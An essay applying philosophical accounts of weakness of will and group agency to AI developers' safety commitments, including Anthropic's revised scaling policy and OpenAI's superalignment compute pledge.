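# Organizational weakness of will and the credibility of AI developers' safety commitments

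## What weakness of will is, and which commitments are in question

Weakness of will is the failure to do what one has judged best, or firmly resolved to do, despite being able to do it. Philosophers have argued about it since Plato, almost always in relation to individuals. But organizations also announce what they will do and then do something else, and some recent examples come from companies that build advanced AI. In September 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause work on a model, or its release, if the required safeguards were not ready (Anthropic, 2023). On February 10, 2026, the company wrote that confidently ruling out one of the policy's capability thresholds (the levels of ability that trigger stricter safeguards) was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it issued a rewritten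 policy without the promise to pause.

One could call that weak, hypocritical, sensible, or unavoidable. The differences between these verdicts are easier to see in a single person first.

### Chip and the chocolate

In *Corporate Weakness of Will* (2024), the philosopher Kenneth Silver starts with an invented man called Chip, who loves chocolate and thinks he has been eating too much of it. Chip expects there to be chocolate at a party on Saturday and decides not to have any. At the party he sees some, eats it, and afterwards regrets it.

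Silver gives six possible explanations for why Chip ate the chocolate and does not choose between them. The look of the chocolate may have led him to overrate it. Temptation may have corrupted his will, if there is such a thing as a will. He may have wanted the chocolate very strongly, or he may not have wanted to abstain strongly enough. He may have reopened a question he had already settled. Or he may just eat whatever is in front of him out of habit, without thinking about his decision.

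The explanation from illusion goes back to Socrates, who in Plato's *Protagoras* denies that weakness of will happens at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) includes the passage where he says that nobody who knows or believes that a better course is open to him will continue with a worse one. On this view, Chip must have briefly thought, at the table, that eating was best. Aristotle replied that this theory "evidently conflicts with experience" (Standard Ebooks translation).

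The denial also has modern defenders. R. M. Hare argued in the 1950s that judging "I ought to do this" commits a person to the command "let me do this", and that anyone who sincerely accepts a command to himself carries it out when the time comes, if he is able. Someone who fails must therefore have been unable to act, or must never have accepted the judgement. In the latter case, he says "I ought" but means only that other people would say he ought. Socrates and Hare thus offer three alternatives to weakness of will, all of which can also apply to a company: the agent changed its judgement, was unable to act on it, or professed it without accepting it.

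But many ordinary lapses do not look like any of them. J. L. Austin described a diner at a college high table who takes two segments of an ice cream dessert that was cut to give each person one. The diner does not snatch or lose control of himself. Austin wrote that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

### Davidson's account and Holton's

Donald Davidson's 1970 paper shaped most of the later debate. He defines a person as acting incontinently if he intentionally does one thing while believing that an alternative is open to him and judging that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Philosophers usually call this akrasia, which means acting against what one judges best at the time.

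Davidson was certain that such actions occur, but he also accepted two principles that seem to rule them out. The first is that people want more to do what they judge to be better. The second is that, if they act at all, they do what they want more when they think they are free to do it. He reconciled these views by distinguishing two judgements. Chip can judge that everything he has considered favours abstaining without concluding outright that abstaining is better, just as a detective can see that all the evidence so far points to one suspect without concluding that he is guilty. Chip does not contradict himself, but he is irrational because he breaks what Davidson called the principle of continence, which is to do what you judge best on all the available reasons. Critics think this account excludes some real cases. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who has drunk much of a bottle of wine the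 night before an early start. Sam says outright that it would be best to stop, but he goes on drinking. Davidson has to deny that Sam really believes what he says.

Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, defines weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution under pressure from the desires it was supposed to defeat. A resolution is an intention that a person forms in advance to withstand an expected temptation. Holton imagines a man who finds every argument for giving up meat convincing but keeps eating it. If he has repeatedly vowed to stop and given in each time, he is weak-willed. If he says without shame that he never intended to stop and never will, he is akratic, and perhaps culpable, but few people would call him weak, because he has made no resolution.

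On Holton's account, dropping a resolution is weak only if doing so is unreasonable. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and is enormously thirsty after one day shows no weakness by drinking. Holding out would be mere stubbornness. In a footnote, Holton adds a qualification that matters a great deal for companies. A person who becomes convinced that his resolution rested on a false premise may drop it without weakness, even if the conviction is itself unreasonable. The exception is a conviction that is only a rationalization, set off by the desires he had resolved to resist.

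The two accounts differ when someone changes his judgement before he acts. Suppose Chip persuades himself at the table that a little chocolate never hurt anyone, and eats it. He is not acting against his judgement, so he is not akratic, but he may still be weak in Holton's sense. Alison McIntyre pointed out that if akrasia is the worse failing, Chip oddly makes himself less blameworthy by making excuses. She thinks failing with a clear head is usually better than failing and rationalizing. Similarly, a developer can break a rule that is still in its policy, which looks like Davidson's case, or rewrite the rule first, which looks more like Holton's.

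Holton once claimed that only his account, which defines weakness of will as breaking a resolution, matched the ordinary idea, but he later withdrew that claim. In a survey by Alfred Mele, 49% of students chose a definition about doing what you believe or know you shouldn't, and 33% chose one about doing what you had decided or intended not to do. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, May and Holton (2010) criticized Mele's studies, ran new experiments, and concluded that the ordinary notion is a loose cluster. Acting against one's judgement and breaking a resolution both count towards it, but neither is enough alone, and people's moral view of the act also matters.

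A slightly looser definition than that of ordinary speech is enough for judging companies. Weakness of will is failing to act on a judgement or resolution, despite being able to, when one still holds it or had no good reason to drop it. Akrasia is then the narrower case.

### What weakness is not

The words "though able" distinguish weakness of will from compulsion. In *What is the Difference between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?*, August Gorman (2023) describes the orthodox view that a compulsive urge is irresistible and a weak-willed one is not, so people deserve blame only for giving in to the latter. But Silver considers a nail-biter who could resist by strapping himself down, though nobody would normally demand that of him. Compulsion is therefore better understood as conduct that the agent could not *reasonably* have resisted.

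Gorman rejects the orthodox view and distinguishes weakness of will from compulsion by the agent's motives. A compulsive agent acts on a desire merely to get rid of it, while a weak-willed agent would, on reflection, give at least some weight to what the desire is for. For example, a weak-willed student who goes to a party instead of revising wants the party itself, not just relief from the desire to go.

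Hypocrisy is what Hare calls lip service, where the speaker never held the judgement or made the resolution. In an honest change of mind, the agent did make a resolution but had good reason to give it up. An agent may also break a resolution by accident, though Silver notes that if Chip has a habit of "forgetting" his resolution at convenient times, he may well blame himself for it.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle explained the incontinent, or weak-willed, man by comparing him to a city that passes all the right decrees and has good laws but doesn't use them. With AI developers, the comparison is reversed, and the weak-willed man helps explain the organization. Developers' safety commitments are something like the city's decrees.

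### Scaling policies, if-then commitments and public benefit corporations

A scaling policy, also called a frontier safety framework, is a developer's published set of rules tying its models' capabilities to required safeguards. Its main component is the if-then commitment, which the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes in general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will, if needed, delay development or release until they are.

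The worked example there is a model that could coach a malicious user through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may release such a model only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get that help from the released version. It may store the model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model) only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If it cannot meet these conditions, it should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, that probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

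Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about the future can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects dangerous models soon can expect safeguards soon, and someone who thinks such models are decades away has agreed to little beyond some testing. Tying safeguards to dangerous models also makes the commitment much like a resolution. The developer gives up little on the day it makes the commitment, and most of the sacrifice comes later, when it has a capable, valuable model and strong reasons to sell it.

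METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. The December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists twelve developers that had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's online list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still included no policy from six signatories, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

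Not every company with a safety policy has promised to stop. By METR's count, which predates Anthropic's rewrite, six of the twelve (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had set conditions for halting both the development and the deployment of a model. Naver, Amazon and xAI had set them only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere for neither. The wording also varied. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" of a model that reaches its critical threshold and that it cannot make safe. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework committed the company to put work on hold or adopt additional protocols, which is much easier to comply with than Meta's promise. xAI listed thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

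All twelve developers also provided for updating their own rules. Anthropic's log lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, and METR's index, *Published company policies*, has since added a ninth, version 3.4. Most of these changes were small. Developers should be able to amend policies on a fast-moving technology, but this also lets them remove a promise without breaking it.

Becoming a public benefit corporation is another kind of commitment, made in the company's charter. Directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose stated in the charter, whereas directors of an ordinary company can put shareholders first. Anthropic took this form, and OpenAI converted its for-profit arm to it in October 2025. The form sets no capability thresholds and requires no pauses, but it lets directors decide whether to sacrifice profit for the stated purpose.

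### Four diagnoses of a broken pledge

If a developer promises to pause at some threshold, comes close to it, and withdraws the promise, that sequence alone does not show whether anything went wrong or, if so, what.

A company that breaks a safety promise shows weakness of will if it meant the promise, could have kept it, and gave it up under the kind of pressure the promise was meant to withstand, such as the prospect of losing revenue or a technical lead. This diagnosis assumes that a company can hold a resolution that is more than the intentions of whoever runs it. If the diagnosis is right, the company needs better self-control and might welcome it.

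If nobody with power over the decision ever intended to pause, however, the company had no resolution to abandon, and the diagnosis is insincerity. Silver suggests looking at the company's record. Weakness is the more likely explanation if the company usually does what it says and the lapse clearly departs from the strategy it has otherwise followed. If the lapse fits that strategy perfectly, the statement was probably marketing, and outsiders should give the next one little weight.

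The withdrawal may also have been a reasonable revision. A developer might discover that its tests cannot show whether a model has crossed the threshold, or that a pause would do no good because others would continue anyway. According to Holton's footnote, a company that sincerely came to believe this would not be weak-willed, even if it had weighed the evidence badly. His exception is hard to apply, because a company with a great deal of money at stake has a motive to conclude that its premise was false, and its public explanation could read much the same whether or not it reached that conclusion honestly.

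The remaining diagnosis is compulsion by competition. The developer admits that pausing would have been right but says it could not pause, because rivals would have taken its customers and researchers and left it bankrupt or irrelevant. On the orthodox view, whether this excuse works depends on how bad the alternative was. Certain ruin might excuse a company where losing a few points of market share would not. Gorman's test, if it applies to companies at all, is harder to pass, because a developer that wants the revenue for its own purposes is not acting merely to get rid of an urge. But if the excuse is valid, blaming one developer will not change much, and the remedy would have to be a rule that also binds its rivals.

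## Whether a company can hold values of its own

A company can be weak-willed only if it has judgements or resolutions of its own to go against. People often speak as if it does, saying that a developer believes its model is safe or intends to delay it. In the 1970s, the philosopher Anthony Quinton argued that such talk is metaphorical, and that ascribing a belief to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to its members. In his example, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws just means that all or most industrial workers are. On that view, a company's commitment to safety is whatever commitment most of its people have, and the company loses it when those people leave.

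Philip Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues, against Quinton, that a group can reach a judgement none of its members shares.

### Three employees and a pay rise

Pettit imagines an employee-owned company whose workers must decide whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree that the answer depends on three questions: whether the danger is serious, whether the measure would work, and whether they can bear the loss of pay. Anyone who answers yes to all three will support the sacrifice, and anyone else will oppose it. The bottom row of the table shows the vote totals.

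| Voter | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Can they bear the loss? | Forgo the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee answers no to one of the three questions, and each to a different one, so every premise passes by two votes to one. But one no is enough for an employee to reject the sacrifice. Without anyone reasoning badly, all three therefore vote against it, even though it follows from the premises the majority accepted.

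A unanimous vote against the conclusion takes at least three premises. With only two, the majorities for them must overlap, and whoever is in both majorities will support the conclusion. It can still lose, however. Take an invented case at an AI developer whose policy requires a pause if a model has crossed a capability threshold and the safeguards are inadequate. A committee of three votes like this:

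| Member | Threshold crossed? | Safeguards inadequate? | Pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each premise, yet two of the three members oppose the pause they imply. The company will therefore pause if the chair asks for votes on the premises and applies the policy, but not if the chair asks for a vote on the pause itself.

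The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found the same pattern in courts with several judges, where a defendant could win or lose depending on whether the judges voted on the verdict or on the findings behind it. More generally, majority votes on connected questions can be inconsistent even when every voter is consistent, a problem Pettit calls the discursive dilemma.

### Why a group would reason from its premises

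A better voting system would not remove the problem. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a theorem about groups whose members each have consistent views, answer every question, and accept whatever follows from their answers. Any procedure that combines their views into a group view that meets the same standards must fail for some combinations of opinion, give some members more weight than others, or settle some questions by the group's answers to other questions instead of by a vote.

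A group that never votes on reasons can still face the dilemma, because its decisions over time can contradict each other. Suppose a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to spend more on everything else. Even if every member's views are consistent, a majority may vote for this too, because a different majority can carry each vote. The party would then have promised to spend more on everything without raising taxes, which Pettit thinks would make it a laughing stock.

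He argues that a group with a purpose can't tolerate this for long. If its positions contradict one another, they can't all serve the same purpose, and members and outsiders will stop believing that it has one. It can sometimes restore consistency by dropping an earlier commitment, but if it always did so, nobody could rely on what it said. It must therefore often follow its past judgements, even against the current wishes of its members. A company's published safety policy is one such judgement.

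Quinton's account fails once a group works this way. In the pay case, the chair can count the votes on the premises and announce that the employees intend to forgo the rise when none of them intends to. They form their individual intentions to go along afterwards, as a result of the group's decision. List and Pettit therefore hold that the group's judgements are not reducible to those of its members. This requires no further substance beyond the members, because what every member thinks and how each is disposed to follow the procedure together determine what the group thinks. But one cannot infer the group's view on a question from the members' views on that same question alone.

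Pettit relies on functionalism to argue that the result deserves to be called a judgement, since the voting tables alone do not show this. Functionalism is the theory that something is a belief or an intention because of what it does, not what it is made of. A belief changes with the evidence, fits with the agent's other beliefs, and steers action towards the agent's goals. If a group's recorded positions do all this reliably, Pettit sees no reason to dismiss them as a mere appearance of belief. Nerve cells are not inherently mental, so having intentions does not require being made of mental material. A group also differs from a puppet because it forms its positions through its own internal procedures.

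He admits that such a group has no perception, memory or feelings of its own. It also has no degrees of belief, since it either holds a position or doesn't. In his words, groups like this are persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety".

### Companies as agents

Peter French, whose 1979 paper *The Corporation as a Moral Person* started much of the modern debate, focused on a company's procedures for making decisions, which he called its corporate internal decision structure. French thought that this structure combines the acts and intentions of many people into a decision that belongs to the company, as Hasnas (2010) explains in *Where is Felix Cohen When We Need Him?* When the company acts on that decision, it acts for its own reasons. French and Patricia Werhane both concluded that a company's responsibility sometimes cannot be redistributed to individuals, "even in principle",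 as Garrett (1989) puts it.

French at first called companies full moral persons, with all the usual rights and duties. Thomas Donaldson replied that a cat about to attack a mouse and a computer alphabetizing names also act intentionally, and asked whether anyone wanted companies to have the vote. French then weakened his claim and called companies moral "actors", which need only act intentionally, weigh arguments about their intentions, and change their behaviour in response to criticism.

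*Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) gives a fuller list of what a group needs to be an agent, starting with purposive flexibility, the ability to pursue goals as circumstances change. Strangers who form a human chain to save a drowning child act together, but nothing about them as a group determines what they would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff instead. A company, by contrast, has standing procedures for deciding what to do next.

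The members must also acquiesce, which means knowingly playing their parts and letting others play theirs. This requirement distinguishes a company from a beehive. Acquiescence does not require enthusiasm or even a free choice, since somebody who takes a job to avoid starvation still takes it intentionally.

The members go along with a voice that they have authorized to speak for the group. Thomas Hobbes thought a single spokesperson could provide that voice. The group then holds a view only once the spokesperson has stated it. Pettit concedes that if everyone merely follows one person, it may be misleading to speak of a group agent, and more accurate to speak of one powerful individual with many helpers. It would be hard to credit an AI developer with values of its own if its chief executive settled every important question alone.

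The members usually have to construct the group's voice. Because of the discursive dilemma, they can't just adopt the majority view on each question. They can check each vote against earlier ones and discuss which to give up if they clash, or hand this task to a committee. When votes do clash, the resulting position has to differ from the majority's on at least one question.

A group with such a voice can make commitments, which is Pettit's fifth element. Someone who merely *reports* an intention and then fails to act on it can say either that he misread his own mind or that he changed it. Someone who *avows* the intention gives up the first excuse, and someone who *pledges* it gives up both. A group can't plausibly say that it misread its own mind, because its authorized voice makes up that mind. Its declarations of intent are therefore always at least avowals, and it can also make pledges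 if it has enough to gain from other people's confidence.

By this test, a developer's promise to pause, in a policy the developer can amend, looks more like an avowal than a pledge, because the developer has kept the right to change its mind. Readers may still have taken it as a pledge.

In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit argues that companies are fit to be held responsible for what they do because they are conversable agents, meaning roughly that others can address them and hold them to their word.

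### Only people act

In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, Manuel Velasquez (2003) says that a central argument for corporate agents rests on a mistake related to the fallacy of division, the assumption that whatever is true of a whole must be true of its parts. A crowd can surround a building even though nobody in it does so alone, and this doesn't make the crowd an additional being. Similarly, a company may do things that no employee does without being an agent separate from its employees.

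Velasquez argued in 1983 that the agent responsible for an act is the one who formed the intention and carried it out by moving a body under that agent's direct control. A company has no such body, and its acts begin with the movements of its staff. It cannot have intentions either, because an intention is something that can be present to a conscious mind, and no single mind is conscious of everything a company is supposed to believe and plan. Velasquez thinks procedures, however elaborate, cannot "transform a metaphorical intention into a real one". When people ascribe intentions to a company, they are describing it *as if* it had them.

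The case against a company having values of its own depends mostly on the requirement of consciousness. Anyone who accepts that requirement can agree with every row of Pettit's tables and still deny that the employees' company has decided anything. Functionalists reject it, as does the philosopher Denis Arnold, who treats an intention as a commitment to future action that several people can share if their plans fit together and they all know that the plans fit. This disagreement is about minds in general, so more facts about companies are unlikely to settle it.

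Hasnas objects to the question itself. In 1935 the legal scholar Felix Cohen mocked a New York court for asking where a corporation was, as if it were a physical thing that could move between states. Cohen thought the court should have asked whether it was fair to let people sue the corporation in New York. Hasnas thinks philosophers make the same mistake when they ask what a company intends. For Hasnas, "the White House", "Congress" and "the New York Knicks" are convenient names for changing networks of people, and saying that a company did wrong is shorthand for saying that some of the people in it did, even if they are hard to identify.

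Hasnas then argues that holding companies morally responsible has no practical effect unless it licenses someone to punish them, and that the punishment would fall on customers, employees and shareholders, most of whom did nothing wrong. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen survived the guilty plea of the partner who ran its work for Enron, but the indictment of the firm itself destroyed it, and more than 85,000 people lost their jobs. The Supreme Court later overturned the firm's conviction. Hasnas accepts that collective punishment can deter, but he considers it unjust. He compares it to punishing parents for their teenagers' crimes, which he says would also deter and also be unjust.

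This is a strong argument against punishing companies, but it leaves open whether they can have judgements. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* assumes for the sake of argument that Pettit has shown companies *can* bear responsibility, and denies only that people *should* assign it to them. Whether companies can have judgements also seems to matter in practice, even if punishment is excluded. Someone deciding whether to rely on a developer's next promise would want to know whether the company's procedures produce positions that last, or whether the promise depends on one executive's mood.

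### Whether the dilemma proves a group mind

In *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, Abraham Roth (2014) accepts the voting results but doubts what Pettit infers from them. In his version, three colleagues at a Chicago airport vote on whether the train into the city is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. Their votes follow the same pattern as the employees', so the group decides to take a train that each of them would reject.

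Roth asks why anyone then gets on the train. If the colleagues are acting against their own judgement, the group has become rational by making its members irrational. Perhaps instead each of them wants the group to be consistent and intends to follow its procedure. Getting on the train then makes sense, but the group differs less from its members. Their intentions explain everything it does, so there is less reason to suppose that the group has a mind as well.

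Another difficulty is explaining how a group carries out its decisions. Pettit holds that individuals always choose whether to act for the group or for themselves. But an intention is supposed to settle what to do. Someone who decides on Tuesday to go cycling on Saturday does not normally deliberate again on Saturday morning. If a group's plan depends on one member, whom Roth calls Andre, and Andre may still decide either way, the question is still open, and it is doubtful whether the group intended to carry out the plan.

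If a group's intention is only a prediction that somebody will act, the group doesn't show weakness of will when nobody does. Roth imagines a university department that wants its chair to reconsider a hiring decision and picks a colleague to say so, but the colleague forgets. On this view, the department has only predicted wrongly, and any failure of resolve is the colleague's. The same would be true of a company whose policy required a pause that the responsible executive never ordered.

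Roth suggests that a member can act *directly* on the group's decision, treating the question as closed, as people do when they act on their own earlier plans. He only sketches this idea and says he is not yet convinced that groups have minds.

Roth's criticism weakens the case for a group mind more than the case for group judgements. Members can intend to follow a procedure without agreeing with its results, so the company's position can still differ from everyone's personal view. But Roth seems right that a decision settles something only if the people who must carry it out regard it as settled. If a developer's executives reopened the question of pausing whenever a pause became expensive, it would be doubtful whether the company had ever resolved to pause.

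### Accepting without believing

Another view is that companies take positions, but that these positions aren't beliefs. People can't usually decide what to believe, because belief responds to evidence even when the evidence is inconvenient. *Accepting* a proposition means adopting it as a basis for action, which people can do for practical reasons. For example, a defence lawyer can accept during the trial that her client is innocent, whatever she privately believes.

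Pettit's procedure for resolving clashes gives this view some support. The invented committee could restore consistency by approving the pause, or by withdrawing its finding either that the model had crossed the threshold or that the safeguards were inadequate. It could do any of these without learning anything new about the model. A person who picked beliefs that way would be deceiving himself. French moved towards this position in 1996, when he conceded that companies "cannot, in any normal sense, desire and believe". He then based corporate intention on plans alone.

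Pettit's partial answer is that a group can pledge its intentions but not its beliefs, because its beliefs have to follow data that it doesn't control. A developer is doing something very like revising a belief when it changes its assessment of a model after failed safety tests, but not when it changes the assessment because the launch date is near.

If companies accept propositions without believing them, they may be incapable of akrasia, because they would have no beliefs about what is best. They could still be weak-willed in Holton's sense, since a plan of the kind French describes could serve as a resolution.

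### Companies as wantons

Harry Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for an agent that has desires but doesn't care which of them it acts on. A smoker who wishes his craving for cigarettes didn't move him to smoke is not a wanton, even if he lights up. He has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, a desire about which of his desires he acts on.

Matthew Lampert, in *Persons, Agents, and Machines*, accepts that well-organized groups are rational agents with intentions, but argues that they must be wantons. He starts from Pettit's admission that a group's desires are either on or off. Members may propose many aims, but none becomes the group's until the group ratifies it. A company therefore can't have an aim while wishing that it didn't. It can only change its mind, wanting something one day and not the next. Only its members can reflect on whether the aim is a good one. Lampert compares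 such a group to a chess computer, which can work out how to win but can't evaluate whether winning is worthwhile.

The most damaging objection to calling companies weak-willed is that they are wantons, agents with no preference about which of their desires they act on. A wanton can't fail in the way a weak-willed smoker does, by acting on a desire that he would rather not act on.

*Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues that designers could not build the missing reflection into a company's rules. Rationality, in the sense needed for the voting tables, is only consistency, so a procedure can supply it by deriving conclusions from whatever premises the members enter. Morality, it argues, cannot be supplied this way. If engineers programmed a robot to follow moral rules, the rules would describe what the robot was going to do, not prescribe what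 it ought to do.

But a company can ratify both a revenue target and a rule, such as a scaling policy, about when that target must give way. The company has then recorded an intention about which of its other intentions should prevail, which is at least structurally similar to the smoker's wish. Unlike the robot's program, the rule does not describe what the company will do, because companies break such rules and their own employees criticize them for it. Lampert could reply that the rule is one more line of code and that a machine that departs from its code is faulty, not weak. Whether that reply succeeds depends largely on whether reflection has to be conscious, the question that again divides Velasquez from the functionalists. Pettit has described how a group can be akratic, while French thought companies less prone to weakness than people.

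### What remains if only people can be weak

Even if the sceptics are right that companies have no values, the people who run them can be weak-willed. A chief executive who promises a pause, still thinks pausing is right when the time comes, and releases the model anyway is weak-willed in the same way as Chip with his chocolate. Several executives can fail like this together, each hoping that a colleague will object first. Critics don't have to show that the company has a mind, but they do have to find out who decided what.

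A company can also be badly designed even if it has no values of its own. Hasnas accepts that Enron was responsible for its traders' misconduct, provided this is shorthand for claims about people. Enron ranked its traders by the money they brought in, paid the best large bonuses and fired the bottom 10 to 15 percent. This encouraged traders to ignore legal and ethical limits, and the managers who kept the system had a duty to maintain a better one. Lampert similarly suggests treating organizations as machines that people can alter, and treating the rights and interests of outsiders as fixed constraints on the organizations' decisions.

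In the hypothetical committee, someone chose whether the three members would vote on the premises or on the pause itself. That choice determined whether the company paused, even though the members' opinions were the same either way.

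## The view that companies can be weak-willed

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike would lead the team. OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over the next four years. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more processors and that it had never received anything close to the promised 20 percent.

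That July, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. The company replied that it had always meant the computing power for safety work across the company, not for one team. The announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also called the new team its main research bet and promised the computing power for aligning superintelligent systems, which is much narrower than safety work in general. It gave no yearly schedule and no method for measuring the fifth. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise as it now interprets it.

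But several philosophers would be willing to call OpenAI itself weak-willed if it meant the promise, the team was supposed to get most of the computing power, and Fortune's sources were right. They disagree about how a company becomes weak-willed, and so about what OpenAI would have had to change.

### Members who act for themselves

Pettit's *Akrasia, collective and individual* (2003) sets out conditions for akrasia that either a person or a group can meet. An agent is akratic if its beliefs, intentions or other attitudes require a certain response and it fails to respond that way, even though it is working normally and circumstances allow the response. Pettit does not count conditions as normal if the agent suffers from blind spots, fixed ideas, bad habits of reasoning, emotional disorders or ineradicable compulsions, or if outside intimidation or temptation has mesmerized it. He admits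 that this notion is broad and may not match what people usually mean by weakness of will.

Many groups can't be akratic even in this broad sense. Opinion polls may show that the public wants lower taxes and more spending on everything. Pettit argues that nobody can fairly accuse the public of betraying its own judgement, because it never committed to having a consistent one. A political party that adopted the same positions would deserve the criticism.

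A company is more like the party. It reasons from its earlier decisions, and because of the discursive dilemma it can end up committed to something that most of its members reject. But it can only act through its members, and the person who has to carry out a decision may be one of those who reject it. Pettit rejects two accounts of what happens in that person's mind. One is that the company takes over, as demons are supposed to possess souls, which he calls crazy. The other is that the person and the company argue inside one mind until they agree. He objects that each may have loyalties that give the other no reason to yield, and that they couldn't settle the matter by tossing a coin, as two people might. Pettit concludes that the individual always decides whether to act in the company's name or in his own.

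An individual may have good reasons for refusing to act on the group's judgement. In a line that Silver quotes, Pettit writes that virtue in the members "may make for akrasia in the group as a whole". For example, a developer might decide to hold back a model, and an engineer might give a hospital access anyway because she thinks it is cruel to withhold a model that could help doctors now. She has acted on her own best judgement and so has shown no weakness of will, but the company has failed to act on its judgement.

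Pettit describes akrasia as a kind of constitutional disorder. An akratic group presents itself as an agent, and so claims a unity that it has not achieved. To gain self-control, it has to change how its members relate to its decisions. Pettit's work on group minds suggests how. If a man learns that someone called PP has overlooked a consequence of PP's beliefs, he has no reason to revise his own beliefs until he realizes that he *is* PP. Similarly, employees have little reason to act on a pledge if they regard it as something the leadership once announced. They have to think of it as something *we* promised. A group can also give certain officers the authority to settle clashes between its decisions.

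At OpenAI, the people who handed out processors may have believed that better products would do more for the company's mission than another alignment experiment. On Pettit's account, they would then not be weak-willed, but the company still would be. The account fits less well if Fortune was right that the leaders refused the requests for processors. An engineer who defies the leadership does not change the company's judgement, but if the leaders keep refusing, the company may have changed its mind without telling anyone.

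### Breaks between an aim and an action

Hernandez Flowerman, in *Weakness of Political Will* (2024), thinks Pettit looks for problems only in the connection between a group and its members. She focuses mainly on governments that do too little about climate change, a failure that commentators often blame on a lack of "political will". Public desire alone does not make up such a will. In a 2019 survey, most Americans thought their country was doing too little about the climate, but public support had not yet produced major climate legislation. She takes a group's will to be the whole system by which it moves itself to act.

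Hernandez Flowerman adapts the philosopher Amélie Rorty's account of individuals to groups. She distinguishes five elements: the aims a group exists to serve, its commitment to achieving them, its options, its judgement or formal intention about what to do, and its action. She then names four breaks between them.

| Break | What goes wrong | Example from US climate policy |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of commitment | The group does not commit itself to realizing its own aims | Polarized parties back incompatible plans, and Congress adopts neither |
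| Failure of rationality | It misjudges its options, or which of them would serve its aims | Politicians aim for 2°C of warming because 1.5°C looks politically impossible |
| True akrasia | It judges a course best but does not decide to follow it | A majority favours a law, and a minority blocks it |
| Failure to follow through | It decides, but does not carry the decision out | The country joins the Paris climate agreement, and the next president withdraws |

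The temperature targets illustrate what philosophers call adaptive preferences. People who can't get something often come to think less of it without noticing. Hernandez Flowerman thinks governments do the same with policies that look infeasible.

Not all of this is weakness of will in the sense of failing to act on a judgement or resolution. A Congress too divided to adopt any plan hasn't yet formed a judgement it could fail to act on. The blocked law is also a doubtful example of akrasia. Hernandez Flowerman treats majority agreement as the measure of what the government judges best, but on her own account a group's attitudes come from its decision procedures. By that standard, the government never judged the bill best if the Senate blocked it, however many people wanted it. A clearer case would be a company whose board formally concludes that releasing a model would be a mistake, but where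 nobody cancels the launch.

The Paris example is better, and it raises the question of whether a country or company is still the same agent under new leaders. Hernandez Flowerman finds it implausible that each new administration is a new agent, because an agent can replace large parts of its internal makeup and remain the same agent. If each administration were a new agent, it could hardly be weak-willed for dropping someone else's resolution. An election also doesn't make every reversal reasonable. In her view, a reversal is unreasonable if it keeps the country from doing what would best serve its aims and nobody has found a better way to serve them. If she is right, OpenAI's pledge did not lapse when the two men who led the team resigned.

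On Hernandez Flowerman's account, the obvious diagnosis is that OpenAI failed to follow through, since it had publicly announced a decision. But its leaders may also have come to see a fifth as unrealistic while customers were waiting for the same chips, and then persuaded themselves that a smaller share was enough. Anyone whose approval the team needed for more processors also had something like a veto. According to Hernandez Flowerman, the remedy depends on where the failure occurred. A group with true akrasia may need to remove veto points, while one whose members' interests conflict with its own may need to change their incentives. OpenAI might have removed the veto by reserving processors that the team could use without asking. Fortune's reporting doesn't establish which of these failures occurred.

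### Routines that outlast decisions

According to Silver, weakness usually originates further down the organization. He imagines a company, Chairs 4 All, whose mission statement puts diversity in hiring and promotion among its highest priorities. Seven years after the company adopted the statement, an audit finds that it is less diverse in both than 90 percent of firms of its size or in its sector and has not improved on any measure. Some of its managers may be prejudiced, but Silver thinks the company is also at fault because it judged correctly what it ought to do and failed to put its commitment into effect.

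Silver's explanation is that executives set a plan while everyone else carries on as before. Recruiters may go on advertising in the same places and asking the same questions because nobody has given them a different way to recruit. This is harder to avoid in larger and more complex organizations. Silver compares these routines to habits: a company may hire the way it always has, just as Chip, the chocolate lover in his example, may eat what is in front of him because he always does.

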